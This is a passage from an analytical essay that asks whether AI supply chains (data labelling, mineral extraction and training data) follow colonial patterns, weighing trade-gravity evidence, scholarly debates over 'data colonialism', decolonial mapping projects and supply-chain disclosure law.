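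*The digital labour of artificial intelligence in Latin America* (2025), a comparison of Argentina, Brazil and Venezuela, describes burdens that don't show up in wage figures: workers keep foreign office hours, work in English, their second language, and have to master translation software that their counterparts in richer countries don't need. Pidoux and colleagues note that outsourcing firms may hire graduates in unrelated subjects, and conclude that companies send the work abroad mainly to save on wages, not to find skills.

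Data workers in rich countries can have bad terms too. *Global Inequalities in the Production of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which covers four countries, finds poorly paid and precarious data work at every level of national income. Venezuela and Madagascar stand out because large parts of the population there work for foreign clients.

The terms vary more for minerals. Madagascar's government gets little revenue from its nickel, but the Congolese government was able to restrict cobalt exports to raise the price. No group of data workers has that kind of power.

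The claim that the pattern is colonial is weakest for data. Most of the text in the training sets with published figures is in English, and much of it presumably comes from rich countries. Developers copied the work of American novelists and Nairobi bloggers alike without asking permission. That may be unfair to both, but it isn't a flow from poor regions to rich ones.

### Do the flows follow old empires?

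*The erosion of colonial trade linkages after independence* (Head, Mayer and Ries, 2010) points out that most of today's independent countries belonged to an empire in 1945. A line on a map from a former colony to a rich country is therefore weak evidence of a colonial pattern, because almost any line out of Africa or South Asia starts in a former colony. A route should count as colonial only if it leads to the country that used to rule the colony and carries more trade than wages, language and distance would predict.

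Mineral supply chains mostly do not follow old colonial ties. Geology determines where the ore is, so colonial influence could show only in who owns the mines and who buys the metal. Belgium ruled the Congo, but Chinese companies now own many of its cobalt mines and refine most of the world's cobalt. Madagascar was a French colony, but its nickel goes largely to Japan and South Korea.

Data work fits the colonial pattern better. *Global Inequalities in the Production of Artificial Intelligence* traces one flow from Africa to Europe, with a branch to China through the Gulf countries, and another from Latin America to North America, with a branch to Europe. *The digital labour of artificial intelligence in Latin America* describes most of the Latin American flows as "legacy colonial patterns" and treats work that Venezuelans do for Russia as an exception. This reading is generous, because Spain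 ruled Argentina and Venezuela, and Portugal ruled Brazil, but the United States ruled none of them. The United States has dominated the region in other ways, but if that is enough to make a route colonial, the word means little more than that one country has power over another.

Several other explanations compete with colonial rule, and they do very differently in Madagascar and Argentina.

| Explanation | Prediction | Madagascar to France | Argentina to the United States |
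|---|---|---|---|
| Colonial rule | Workers serve clients in the country that ruled them | Fits | Doesn't fit, since Spain ruled Argentina |
| Wages | Workers in poorer countries serve clients in richer ones | Fits | Fits |
| Language | Workers serve clients who speak their language | Fits | Doesn't fit, since the work is in English |
| Law | Similar legal systems make contracts easier | Fits | Fits poorly, since the systems differ |

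Madagascar is the best example of a colonial route, but it is one of the least useful cases for distinguishing between the explanations, because all of them predict it. Argentina at least shows that wages and workers' wish for dollars can create a route without the other three factors.

Trade agreements can also open a route for data between countries with no colonial tie. *Digital Bandung* (Musavuli, 2025) describes an agreement that the United States and Malaysia signed in October 2025. Malaysia, a former British colony, promised to allow data to cross its border and not to impose digital services taxes that discriminate against American companies. If more Malaysian data now ends up on American computers, this agreement will be part of the reason.

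### What a regression can separate

Economists compare explanations like these with a gravity model, so called because trade, like gravity, grows with the size of two bodies and shrinks with the distance between them. Head, Mayer and Ries (2009), in *How remote is the offshoring threat?*, fitted one to trade in services among 65 countries from 1992 to 2006. Somewhat simplified, it looks like this:

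log(services A sells to B) = A's term + B's term − *a* × log(distance) + *b* × colonial tie + *c* × shared language + *d* × shared legal origins

A's term has a separate value for each year, so it accounts for whatever makes A attractive to all buyers, including its wages. The colonial tie is 1 if the two countries have ever had a colonial relationship and 0 otherwise. *b* therefore measures the extra trade between a former ruler and its former colony that wages, distance, language and law don't explain.

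Head and colleagues estimated *b* at 0.471 for a group of business services that includes call centres, and at 0.670 for computer and information services. The model uses logarithms, so two countries with a colonial tie trade e^0.471, or about 1.6, times as much in business services as a similar pair without one, and almost twice as much in computer services. These estimates support the claim about routes.

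However, a shared language seemed to halve trade in business services (*c* was −0.714), and Head and colleagues call this negative sign perverse. *Trade in Services*, another gravity study, found that a common language and wealth were the two most important causes of trade in services. If the estimate for language is wrong, the estimate for the colonial tie may be wrong too, because the two ties often go together. It is safer to add the coefficients for all three ties. For a pair of countries with a colonial history, a common language and similar legal systems, the sum is 0.471 − 0.714 + 0.575 = 0.332, which means about 1.4 times as much trade in business services as a pair with none of these ties. For computer services, the three ties together still about double trade.

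Even this result can't simply be applied to AI. The figures stop in 2006, before most of today's data work existed. They also leave out French service imports from most of France's former African colonies, and Madagascar isn't on the chart of French imports. The 65 countries include Australia, Canada and Ireland, which Britain once ruled and which are now rich, so part of the effect may come from trade that nobody would call exploitative. The same economists found in their 2010 study that colonial trade links weaken over time, so the estimate may be too high for today.

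Holding language constant can also hide part of the colonial effect. Many people in Madagascar speak French because France ruled the country, so when a Paris company hires them for their French, that hiring is a result of colonial history. In the regression, it counts as an effect of language. A fair test would report the colonial effect with and without language and law in the model. The first estimate would show whether colonial rule matters beyond the language and laws it left behind, and the second would come closer to its full effect.

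Hiring on Upwork, a website where companies find freelancers, is closer to data work than most trade in services is. *Digital Labor Markets and Global Talent Flows* (Horton, Kerr and Stanton, 2017) fits a gravity model to Upwork contracts. Clients in one country paid more in total to workers in another when the income gap between the two countries was among the largest. They also paid more when the countries shared a language, but that result depended on how the paper measured language. The paper doesn't discuss colonial ties.

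The rankings still reflect some colonial history. American clients bought the most from freelancers in the United States, followed by India and the Philippines. They bought about a tenth as much from China as from either India or the Philippines. English is widespread in India because of British rule and in the Philippines because of American rule. Ukraine and Russia also ranked high, though no English-speaking country ruled them, so having been ruled by one helps but isn't necessary.

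Horton and colleagues also found that routes persist. If one pair of countries had 10% more business than another before 2011, it had about 3.7% more afterwards, other things being equal. Clients who hire successfully in a country tend to hire there again. A small head start from colonial times could therefore last for decades, even if clients don't know or care how it began.

Researchers still need to run a regression like these on data-work contracts. It would be especially useful to include French-speaking countries that France didn't rule, such as the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC), a former Belgian colony. If French clients hire far more in Madagascar than in the DRC, after researchers allow for war and poor internet access, French rule probably has an effect of its own. If they hire about as much in both, language explains where the work goes. The main obstacle is that most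 companies keep their contracts secret, though web traffic to labelling platforms would be a rough substitute.

For now, colonial rule appears to have shaped some of the routes in data work, probably in large part through language. It explains much less about where the minerals go or why Argentines work for American platforms.

### Telegraph wires and terms of service

In the late nineteenth century, the British South Africa Company was putting up telegraph wires in the land of King Lobengula, who ruled the northern Ndebele in what is now Zimbabwe. His advisers suspected that white men meant to tie up the king with the wires. Couldry and Mejías (2026) retell the story in *Colonialismo de datos* because the advisers were right to distrust the company, even though they misunderstood what the wires were for. The company went to war with the Ndebele in 1893, and one of its pretexts was that local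 people stole the copper wire. The telegraph helped it move troops. By 1930, European settlers made up 5% of the population and held about half the land.

The story shows that a promise of progress can disguise a seizure of land, but governments and companies also promise progress when they build railways or dams, often in their own country. A justification is more distinctively colonial when it denies that certain people have a valid claim to what they hold, as *terra nullius* did. In a talk, Couldry and Mejias (2019) found a hint of this in the business cliché that "data is the new oil". The phrase likens data to a resource lying in the ground, but data about people exists only because they said or did something.

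Their best-known comparison is with the *Requerimiento* ("requirement"), a statement that Spanish conquerors read out to Indigenous people in the Americas, who couldn't understand it. It told them to accept Spanish rule and the superiority of the Catholic Church, or face dispossession and enslavement. *Data Grab* (Mejias and Couldry, 2024) similarly compares clicking "Accept" on a website's terms and conditions to colonised people signing contracts they didn't understand.

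The comparison is right that one side writes the text, the other can't negotiate and in practice doesn't read it, and the writer then treats a formality as consent. However, the penalties for refusing are completely different. Colonized people who refused faced slavery, while someone who declines a photo app's terms has to do without the app, which can be serious if an employer or school insists on it.

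The comparison with the *Requerimiento* also fits only part of the AI supply chain. OpenAI took Māori recordings from the internet without asking anyone to click "Accept", and the Royal Free's patients never saw a form. *Terra nullius* is a closer precedent for those cases, because the companies acted as though they needed no one's permission. People in London and Nairobi accept much the same terms, so the *Requerimiento* can't help show that AI companies treat poorer regions in a colonial way.

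### Compradors, creoles and capitalism

Quinn Slobodian, a historian at Boston University, criticizes this way of talking in *Digital Bandung*, a 2026 essay in The Ideas Letter that shares Musavuli's title. Slobodian is glad that writers on technology now discuss land, energy and power instead of brainwashing, but thinks most of them have too simple a picture of what empires were.

An empire is usually defined as a large, expanding state that rules different peoples in different ways. In past empires, companies often arrived first, but states generally followed and took over. Slobodian argues that today's technology companies look more like twentieth-century multinationals, which could also frighten poor countries by threatening to leave. States have become better at blocking digital services or forcing companies to obey, as Brazil did with Elon Musk's X.

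Empires also depended on local intermediaries, or compradors, who found goods for the colonisers or governed on their behalf. Rulers delegated to get the largest return for the smallest outlay. Slobodian objects that writers on data colonialism mention these intermediaries only in passing and divide the world into colonisers and colonised.

Colonial trade was unequal, but it ran in both directions. Colonisers brought goods that local people wanted, and took spices, furs, copper and enslaved people. Silver from Potosí in Bolivia mattered more for what it could buy in China than for what reached Spain, because China wanted little else that Europe had. Slobodian writes that empire "connected", while "leaving blood streaks in its wake".

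Users of technology also benefit from it. They enjoy videos, save trips to the shops, and hear from people they admire. Slobodian thinks critics who dismiss these benefits as a "myth of convenience" can't explain why so few people want to be liberated.

Many users also share in the profits. More than half of Americans have money in the stock market, directly or through pensions and funds, and technology companies make up a large part of that market. Slobodian suggests calling these users "digital creoles" instead of "digital natives", because they are exploited but also benefit. He sees few parallels to this in the history of empires.

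On this view, capitalism explains the rest. Companies look for cheap labour, weak rules and new markets, as they did before smartphones existed. Slobodian accepts that the term "empire" can rouse people who live beside a polluting data centre, but he doubts that it helps them understand what is happening.

Some of these points are stronger objections to a caricature of colonialism than to the idea itself. Quijano already described an association between the dominant groups of unequal countries, so his theory would predict compradors. The idea of compradors also helps explain the outsourcing firms and government agencies that bring data work to Nairobi. If colonial trade included goods that local people wanted, then a relationship can be colonial even when people enjoy the phones it provides.

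The point about shares is stronger, but mainly for the United States, because an American with a pension fund is hard to describe as colonised. A Kenyan moderator on a three-month contract probably owns few technology shares, as do most people in the villages around the Atacama salt flat. This uneven ownership counts against Couldry and Mejias's claim that data colonialism happens everywhere in much the same way, and supports older theories that separate North from South. Even a person who does own shares, such as $500 worth in a pension fund, may lose more from low wages than they gain from Nvidia's profits.

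The appeal to capitalism is the hardest to answer, but it can be tested. If capitalism alone explained the pattern, companies would buy services wherever the price and quality were best, and a colonial past would make no difference. Head and colleagues found that it did make a difference, at least up to 2006. A defender of Slobodian could reply that capitalists always use whatever connections they find. That is probably true, but the defender would then be conceding that colonial rule left them some of those connections.

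### The reply

In *AI's Colonial Reckoning*, Couldry and Mejias (2026) reduce colonialism to two principles: the drive to seize vast assets around the world for the benefit of a small elite, and the way of thinking that justifies the seizure. They argue that AI companies fit both, because they treat almost everything that writers, artists and musicians have made as fair game for training, and because their data centres use so much land and so many natural resources.

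They agree with Slobodian that capitalism still organises the world economy. They say they aim to trace the colonial continuities that led to this stage of capitalism, and they don't regard the present as "a cheap copy of the past". They also insist on separating colonialism from empire, which they associate with political structures. That distinction answers some of Slobodian's objections, because Amazon's lack of governors or an army then matters less. But it doesn't help Hao and others who call the companies empires.

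The two principles are very broad. An oil company that bought fields on several continents and claimed to bring development could satisfy both, even if every seller was a rich landowner in Texas or Norway. Neither principle includes rule by outsiders, which separates colonialism from other kinds of taking, or the ranking of peoples, which is central to Quijano's work. If both were added, the theory would still apply to the old telegraph company and perhaps to parts of the data-work industry, but hardly to a novelist in Boston whose books were used to train a chatbot.

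The principles also don't require the pattern to follow the old colonial routes. Slobodian quotes an earlier prediction by Couldry and Mejias that data colonialism's footprint will be "overlaid upon the 500-year-old map of historical colonialism". Researchers could check this geographic prediction, but the definition in the reply would hold even if the prediction were false.

The two sides agree that technology companies have too much power, that capitalism drives them, and that the present differs from the past. They disagree about whether the colonial past is a cause of the present or mainly a source of comparisons, and about where to look for help. Slobodian is willing to consider national governments, trade unions and cooperatives, while Couldry and Mejias have warned that governments can use technological sovereignty for nationalist ends.

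### The journalist's word and the Pope's

Hao was careful with the comparison at first. In MIT Technology Review's *Artificial intelligence is creating a new colonial world order* (2022), she described European colonialism as the violent capture of land, the extraction of resources and the exploitation of people to enrich the conquering country. She warned that equating the AI industry with this history would diminish past traumas, but she thought the similarities were worth examining. She made the comparison much more bluntly in the title of her book on OpenAI, *Empire of AI* (2025).

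"Empire" suits a book about a company, because it draws attention to the people in charge and their ambitions. It is less useful on a map of a supply chain, because an empire usually has one center, while here OpenAI is a customer of Microsoft, Microsoft is a customer of Nvidia, and Nvidia depends on TSMC. Slobodian also objects to a line that Hao likes to end her speeches with, "when people rise, empires fall", because empires fell for many reasons and what came next was often bad too.

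Other writers use different terms for the pattern. *Beyond techno-feudalism* (Smyrnaios, 2026) rejects the idea that technology companies are new feudal lords and proposes the term "digital imperialism" instead.

The most prominent person to use the word "colonialism" is Pope Leo XIV. In *Magnifica Humanitas*, a letter to the Catholic Church about AI, he writes that "even today, colonialism assumes new forms" and that it now "appropriates data" (Leo XIV, 2026, paragraph 178). He is referring to health records, genetic maps and population data from regions with weak institutions, which outsiders often collect in the name of aid, research or innovation. He argues that whoever holds such data can decide before anyone else who will get medicines and investment.

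Couldry and Mejias describe the passage as a warning about "global corporate domination". Elsewhere in the letter, Leo says that private companies have more resources than many governments. But he names no company or industry in paragraph 178, and an aid agency or a university could do what he describes. He is also writing about particular regions, though he gives no example, so his idea is closer to the claim about unequal terms than to the claim that colonialism affects everyone with a phone. The Royal Free case shows that the same thing can happen in a rich country. A documented case from a poorer country would be needed to show whether the terms are worse there.

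In paragraph 173, Leo covers the rest of the supply chain, including people who label data and moderate content for minimal wages, and children who crush ore for rare earths. The best-known reports of child labour in electronics concern cobalt, which isn't a rare earth, but his general point about dangerous work is still right.

Leo's use of the word has a historical weight that Hao's and Slobodian's can't, because of the papacy's own history. The *Requerimiento* cited a pope's grant of American lands to Spain. In paragraph 176, Leo acknowledges that earlier popes helped to regulate and legitimise forms of subjugation, including in some cases the enslavement of "infidels", and asks for pardon in the name of the Church.

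### Would another word lead to different action?

Leo's own proposals would make sense even to a buyer who thinks the problem is ordinary exploitation rather than colonialism. He wants people to decide how others use their data and for whose benefit. In paragraph 179 he calls for more transparent supply chains and asks companies and investors to check for forced labour in advance.

Digital sovereignty, a country's control over the data, networks and software it depends on, is more closely connected to the colonial argument. In *Digital sovereignty is in the fine print*, Ramos and Stojmenova Duh (2026) argue that most countries rely on cloud services and software from a handful of powerful companies, which leaves their governments vulnerable to those companies' decisions. Musavuli names his plan after the 1955 conference in Bandung, Indonesia, where leaders of newly independent countries sought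 their own path between the great powers. He wants African countries to build regional data centres, write their own rules and negotiate with technology companies as a group. His examples are persuasive. In March 2024 damage to undersea cables cut off millions of people in West Africa from the internet, and in October 2025 a failure at Amazon's cloud business disrupted payments and other services on several continents.

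These are good reasons to have a backup, but they apply equally to countries that were never colonies. For Musavuli, the colonial history adds a political lesson. He cites Kwame Nkrumah, Ghana's first leader, who warned that formal independence means little if outsiders control the main parts of the economy. A country that took this seriously would consider who owns its data centres, who can switch them off and where the profits go, as well as where they are located. Independence in chips would also be hard to achieve, since even the largest American companies depend on a factory in Taiwan.

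Sovereignty can also strengthen governments that censor or exploit their own people. Slobodian observes that China has gone furthest in controlling its own internet, and that its censorship puts off most critics of Silicon Valley. In *Fighting the Colonial Extractivism of Artificial Intelligence*, Bruns (2025) reports Couldry's remark at a conference that governments exploit data about everyday life just as businesses do. Villagers in Maconí and the Atacama have already had disputes with their own governments over water and lithium. If those governments took control of data as well, the villagers would still have reason to ask how they would benefit.

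Hao draws a different conclusion. Mahale's *How the imperial myth of AI's inevitability fuels resource extraction* quotes her as saying in an interview that "the only way to develop decolonial AI systems is to be local". Te Hiku's speech recogniser is a good example of this. But being local isn't enough, because algorithmic coloniality can arise even when the programmers and the data are local.

Calling the pattern colonial makes little practical difference to data workers at first. The African moderators' union wants better pay, psychological support and protection from sudden dismissal, and it can demand these from Meta or Sama without proving any link to the British Empire. Slobodian would probably prefer this approach, since he admires technology workers who talk about strikes instead of serfdom.

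Colonial history matters more when someone asks who owes what to whom. A moderator's claim to a fair wage is a claim against the employer and its client. If Malagasy data workers argued that France owed them something that Japan didn't, they would need that history, along with evidence that French rule helped create their industry and its low wages.

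## What would make a map decolonial

A map can describe colonial patterns without changing them. Crawford and Joler put miners, factory workers and Jeff Bezos on one sheet, but their map didn't change how much power any of them had. The villagers in Kalimantan made their map to keep control of a forest. If the government had accepted it, they would have secured that control whether or not the map mentioned Dutch rule. Writers call both kinds of map decolonial because they disagree about what decolonisation is.

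### Giving back the land

The strictest definition comes from *Decolonization is not a metaphor* (Tuck and Yang, 2012), which uses the word only for the return of Indigenous land and life. At American education conferences, Tuck and Yang kept hearing casual calls to "decolonize our schools", often from speakers who never mentioned Indigenous peoples. They argue that civil rights and better schools may be worth having, but are different projects and can conflict with the return of land.

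Their example is Occupy Oakland, a protest camp in California that opposed the wealth of the richest 1%. In December 2011 its general assembly rejected a proposal to rename the movement "Decolonize Oakland". Redistributing the wealth of the 1% to everyone else would still leave that wealth on land taken from Native Americans, who made up 0.9% of the population.

Tuck and Yang distinguish settler colonialism, in which colonisers come to stay and want the land itself, from external colonialism, in which they carry off valuable parts of a place to enrich themselves elsewhere. Their current examples of what is carried off include cadmium and other minerals for high-tech devices. In a settler country such as the United States, Tuck and Yang want all the land returned. Where colonisers mainly extracted wealth, decolonisation could involve formerly colonised people seizing that wealth.

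For AI, this shifts attention from data sets to the land under mines and data centres. Even a perfectly balanced image data set would return nothing to the tribes around Thacker Pass in Nevada. The Congolese government's cobalt quotas are closer to what Tuck and Yang mean by decolonization than any diagram is, although the money from them may never reach the people who live beside the pits.

Tuck and Yang also describe "settler moves to innocence", ways of relieving guilt without giving up land, power or privilege. Calling every oppressed group colonised is one of them, because it suggests that nobody is a settler. Couldry and Mejias are open to this objection when they apply the idea of data colonialism to everyone whose data is taken by companies, though they say its effects are worst where it overlaps with older colonialism.

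Raising awareness can be another such move. Tuck and Yang think it is worth teaching people to recognise colonialism, but warn that learning this can feel like change even when nobody gives up any land. They add that settler scholars may gain professionally from appearing self-aware, a concern that is relevant when a diagram of empire wins prizes.

### Wider meanings

Many people now use the word "decolonisation" more broadly. poco.lit.'s *Decolonization is not (just) a metaphor* (2023) mentions its use in debates about street names and museum collections. Zimeta (2023), in *Why AI must be decolonized to fulfill its true potential*, argues that missing data, Western bias and extractive business models make AI less effective and perpetuate historic harms. A company could buy more African data purely out of self-interest, to make its AI more effective, and Tuck and Yang would be unlikely to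 call that decolonisation.

*Decolonial AI* (Mohamed, Png and Isaac, 2020) defends a wider meaning more carefully. It separates territorial decolonisation, which dissolves colonial relations, from structural decolonisation, which undoes colonial patterns in economics, language, culture and thought. Structural decolonisation, the paper's concern, can mean replacing English as the unquestioned language of teaching, as the Kenyan writer Ngũgĩ wa Thiong'o urged. It can also mean making room for neglected kinds of knowledge, or asking whose interests a piece of research serves.

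Couldry and Mejias also take colonialism literally, but they think people can resist the taking of data in its own right. They want people who are usually excluded from debates on computing standards and legal policy to lead those debates.

*Decolonial AI as Disenclosure* (Mollema, 2024) takes the idea of disenclosure from the philosopher Achille Mbembe. It proposes abolishing the borders that Western AI development creates or reinforces, whether political, ecological or epistemic (between what counts as knowledge and what doesn't). But communities sometimes want borders of their own. Te Hiku Media, for example, licenses Māori speech to keep companies from taking it.

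Tuck and Yang's definition has also caused a dispute about Black Americans, whose ancestors were brought by slave traders to land that settlers had taken from others. Garba and Sorentino criticised the definition in their 2020 essay "Slavery is a metaphor". In *Decolonization is a Political Project*, Gupta, Lookabaugh and colleagues reply that such criticism denies Indigenous sovereignty and needlessly presents decolonisation as anti-Black.

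A definition based on land can't determine what a moderator in Nairobi should earn, and Tuck and Yang's text allows for other remedies outside settler countries. But they are right that somebody has to give something up, and that applies to wages and data as well as land. At a minimum, a decolonial map should help people who have lost control of their land, labour or data regain some of it.

### Seeing everything from nowhere

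A world map shows the Earth from a position that nobody occupies. Donna Haraway, an American scholar of science and feminism, called this kind of view the "god trick" in *Situated Knowledges* (1988). She was writing about scientific images in general. Her examples included colour pictures of the outer planets in a National Geographic anniversary volume, which looked like snapshots although technicians had assembled them from digital signals. *The god trick and the idea of infinite technological vision* applies the idea to Google's satellite maps, which are also assembled from many photographs and depend on a choice of projection.

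Haraway objected to the view from nowhere because no one is responsible for what it leaves out. She considered relativism, the idea that every view is equally good, a "god trick" too, because someone who claims to be everywhere equally has no particular position either. She wanted reliable accounts of a real world from people who say where they are looking from and let others challenge them.

By this standard, a diagram of the Echo should include information about the people who drew it as well as about Amazon. Crawford worked partly for Microsoft, which competes with Amazon in cloud computing, and she and Joler knew many of the mines only through other people's reports. Knowing this helps readers judge which links to check, though it doesn't make any of the links wrong.

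*Calculating Empires* partly meets Haraway's standard, since Crawford's research project describes any exhibition on that scale as subjective. Haraway would probably want more, because "subjective" can excuse almost anything. The claim that a ton of latex took 900,000 trees is wrong from every point of view. Museums add another difficulty, because the Bolivian miner shown to visitors in Venice can't look back at them or object.

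Haraway thought there were good reasons to trust the view from below more than the view from above, but she warned against romanticising it and against outsiders who claim to see from that position. The African union's map supports both her trust in the view from below and her warning against romanticising it. Former moderators knew which firms disguised their work, which outsiders would have missed, but the map also lists an implausible three million employees for one company.

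### Why a wide view is still necessary

People at one end of a supply chain usually can't see the other. A data labeller may not know the client's name, and a diver mining tin off Bangka can't tell whose speaker will contain it. In *Alexa's Body*, Bruder credits Crawford and Joler's map with joining seemingly unrelated kinds of extraction into one "body". Couldry and Mejias similarly argue that resistance always happens locally but will miss its target if it ignores the global scale of what it opposes. Haraway herself wanted connections across the earth, including the ability to partly translate knowledge between communities that differ in power.

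A mapmaker could combine local maps into a wider one and mark who vouches for each part. Content moderators could map their offices, and villagers in the Atacama could map their water. The links between these sites would be the hardest part, because they have no residents to map them. Someone would have to trace the shipments and contracts, and an academic with time and library access may be the right person.

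But Bruder, an anthropologist of design, doubts that making people aware of the exhausted workers behind a device is enough. He would prefer designers to disrupt the smooth experience of using it, so that users notice they are part of the system, and to support warehouse workers who resist surveillance.

### Five questions for a map

The arguments about land and viewpoint can be turned into practical tests:

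- **Who chose the question?** Globaia asked where the supply of chips might fail. People living beside a mine would probably have asked something else.
- **Who owns the data?** A researcher can carry off stories and water measurements as easily as a company can. The people concerned should at least have copies and be able to refuse some uses.
- **Whom could the map expose?** Exact locations of informal mines could help an inspector looking for child labour, but also the police who want to clear the diggers out. Being left out can do harm too. Tuck and Yang observe that Indigenous people often appear in American statistics only as an asterisk, because the sample seems too small to report.
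- **Who can correct it?** Readers need sources to find a mistake, and people on the map need a way to get it changed.
- **Who uses it?** A map that villagers can take to a land office may do more for them than one that thousands of people admire in a museum.

The answers can conflict. For example, a court may want exact coordinates, but these also make it easier to find the people who live or work at those locations.

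### Lubumbashi and Cyprus

In 2026 the architecture studio HAAU, with Aleksandar Borissov, drew the ground of Lubumbashi, a city in the Congo's mining region, in section. A section is a vertical cut, like the drawings architects use to show the floors of a building. According to the project's essay on the website Critical Playground, aerial photographs encourage uniform expansion, while a section can show what lies beneath the surface and how people relate to it. One drawing treats the ground as a resource to measure and optimise, and the other treats it as a place of shared histories where residents would build slowly and together.

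A vertical cross-section suits mining because a world map reduces even a deep pit to a dot. The essay argues that mining communities know the ground through daily contact with it, but the credits name no residents. The essay also puts the region's share of the cobalt "used in AI processors and data center cables" at about 74%. That is roughly the Congo's share of cobalt mined for all purposes, and most cobalt goes into batteries.

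Involving residents would also bring risks. If diggers mapped the seams they work, a company or the police could use the map to find the diggers. A vague map would protect them better but be of little use to them in a land dispute.

The Cyprus project is a role-playing game begun in 2024 by an artist at the Cyprus University of Technology. The artist wanted to find out how Western AI models portray Cyprus, which was a British colony until 1960. The player is a mapmaker returning to a home town that AI companies have colonised. They ask real chatbots and image generators about the town, judge the answers, and draw the place as the models present it. Some characters are colonial agents, whom the player can unmask by looking for misplaced fingers or asking something only a local would know.

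Between November 2024 and January 2026, 33 people who live in Cyprus or identify as Cypriot played the game. On a scale from 1 to 5, 31 rated the images of their local reality 3 or lower, including 16 who rated them 1. One player reported halloumi that looked like brie. The text scored higher, with 3 as the most common rating. Fifteen players felt they were seeing Cyprus through a tourist's eyes, and two described something like a god's-eye view.

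These results are a good record of what players noticed, but weak evidence of a colonial cause. The story presents AI companies as colonisers from the start, and each player chose which models to use. One player complained of too many mosques, while another found a prominent local mosque missing. It would help to repeat the game in Sicily, which also attracts tourists but was never a British colony. If the models did just as badly there, tourism would be the better explanation.

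The table applies the five questions to these two projects, the Echo diagram and the union's map.

| Question | Echo diagram | African union's map | Lubumbashi drawings | Cyprus game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the question? | Crawford and Joler | The union and researchers | The architects | The artist, though players choose the places |
| Who has the data? | The makers, largely from published sources | The project, while two former workers have their own contracts | The architects | Players make the maps and the artist analyses them |
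| Whom could it expose? | Few individuals, since it shows types of worker | Moderators, if employers could identify them | Diggers, if it gave locations | Few people, since players choose what to reveal |
| Who can correct it? | The makers | The union and researchers | The architects | Players, but only their own maps |
| Who uses it? | Readers and museums | The union | Mainly designers | Players and gallery visitors |

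The union's map does best at sharing control, but that doesn't make it accurate, and some of its figures are badly wrong. The Cyprus players have less control than it may seem, because they can redraw their towns but can't retrain the models that produced the errors.

### What AI researchers could do

The people who build the models could act on such corrections. Mohamed and colleagues, two of whom worked at DeepMind, propose three tactics for AI researchers.

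They first ask for a "critical technical practice", an idea from the computer scientist Philip Agre. Researchers would question their own assumptions while building systems, instead of leaving ethics to a review at the end. For example, a fairness researcher would ask whom a definition of fairness protects, and a safety researcher would ask whose values a system is supposed to follow and who has the power to decide.

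They also want "reverse tutelage", in which people at the centre of power learn from those at its edges. This could happen through citizens' juries, joint design with the affected community, or documents that describe what a data set contains and leaves out. In one case they cite, users exposed the limits of a program that scores comments for toxicity, and its developers improved later versions. The equivalent for a map would be a public list of corrections.

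Finally, they propose building political communities in which developers and users work together out of solidarity rather than benevolence. They point to groups such as Data for Black Lives and the Deep Learning Indaba, an African machine learning organisation.

Mohamed and colleagues think good intentions are not enough, and they cite the consultancy Cambridge Analytica as an example. It tried out its tools on elections in Nigeria in 2015 and Kenya in 2017, partly because data protection was weaker there than in Britain. They ask why this drew international attention only after Western democracies were affected. A researcher who asked that question early might refuse to test a system abroad that would be illegal at home.

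Mohamed and colleagues say their tactics are not a complete solution, and that dividing the world into centres and edges can oversimplify it. A more serious weakness is that a company could adopt all three tactics and still make every decision itself. A citizens' jury has little power if the company can ignore its verdict. Tuck and Yang would probably ask what DeepMind was prepared to give back. One answer would have been to give patients a veto over new uses of the hospital records DeepMind received in London.

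### What have the maps changed?

Crawford and Joler warned that transparency alone does not shift power. Journalists, lawyers and local campaigners brought about most of the documented changes so far, some of them before the maps were made.

In February 2022, *Time* published an investigation of Facebook moderation in Nairobi, and in May the former moderator Daniel Motaung sued Meta and Sama. Moderators voted to form a union in 2023. The union's mapping project began in August 2024, and in September Kenya's Court of Appeal ruled that Meta could face trial there. The project's most concrete gain for workers was two sets of employment papers, which they obtained through data protection law.

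A map that links a company to a mine may also fall short of what a court needs. In 2019 Congolese families sued Apple, Google's parent company, Microsoft, Dell and Tesla over children killed or injured while mining cobalt. An American appeals court rejected the claim in 2024, holding that buying cobalt through a global supply chain did not make the companies participants in a venture with those who used forced labour. To help in a case like this, a map would have to show how much control the buyer had over the mine as well as where the cobalt went.

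Opponents may push back when a counter-map influences a court. In Sarawak in 2001, a judge relied on a longhouse community's map and ruled for the villagers. Later that year the state legislature restricted land surveying to licensed surveyors, which made such maps harder to produce, and in 2005 an appeal court reversed the ruling.

Maps have had little visible effect on what companies disclose. Intel started asking about its minerals in 2009, nine years before the Echo diagram. In Cerrillos, residents found the water figure in Google's environmental report, and pressure on Google then came from a campaign and a court.

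In September 2019 Crawford and Paglen put pressure on the makers of ImageNet with an art project that let people try its labels on their own photographs. Within days, the makers announced that they would remove 600,000 pictures. They had already been working on the problem, so the project probably affected the timing and publicity more than the decision to remove the pictures.

Even compulsory disclosure has limits. Campaigners helped win the American law on conflict minerals in 2010. In 2017, after a court struck down part of the resulting disclosure rule, the financial regulator's staff said they would not recommend action against companies that left out the most demanding checks. Nvidia was still filing reports under the rule in 2025. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found in 2024 that the rule had not reduced violence in the eastern Congo.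 The EU's rule, in force since 2021, covers importers of the ores and metals, so it doesn't apply to a company that imports finished chips.

The EU's due diligence directive requires companies to prevent or remedy harm in their supply chains as well as report it. The EU adopted it in 2024 but cut it back before any company had to comply. The revised version, agreed in December 2025, will apply from July 2029 to EU companies with more than 5,000 employees and a turnover above €1.5 billion, and to foreign companies with that much turnover in the EU. Lawmakers also removed the EU-wide rules on civil liability, so whether a miner or moderator can sue will depend on national law.

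The revision also dropped the duty to map supply chains comprehensively. Companies will instead survey them more generally, using reasonably available information, then look more closely where harm seems most likely. This gives outside mapmakers an opportunity, because a client can't easily claim ignorance of working conditions that a union has already published. The union would need to give dates and sources and check its headcounts, since one obvious mistake could give the client an excuse to dismiss the rest.
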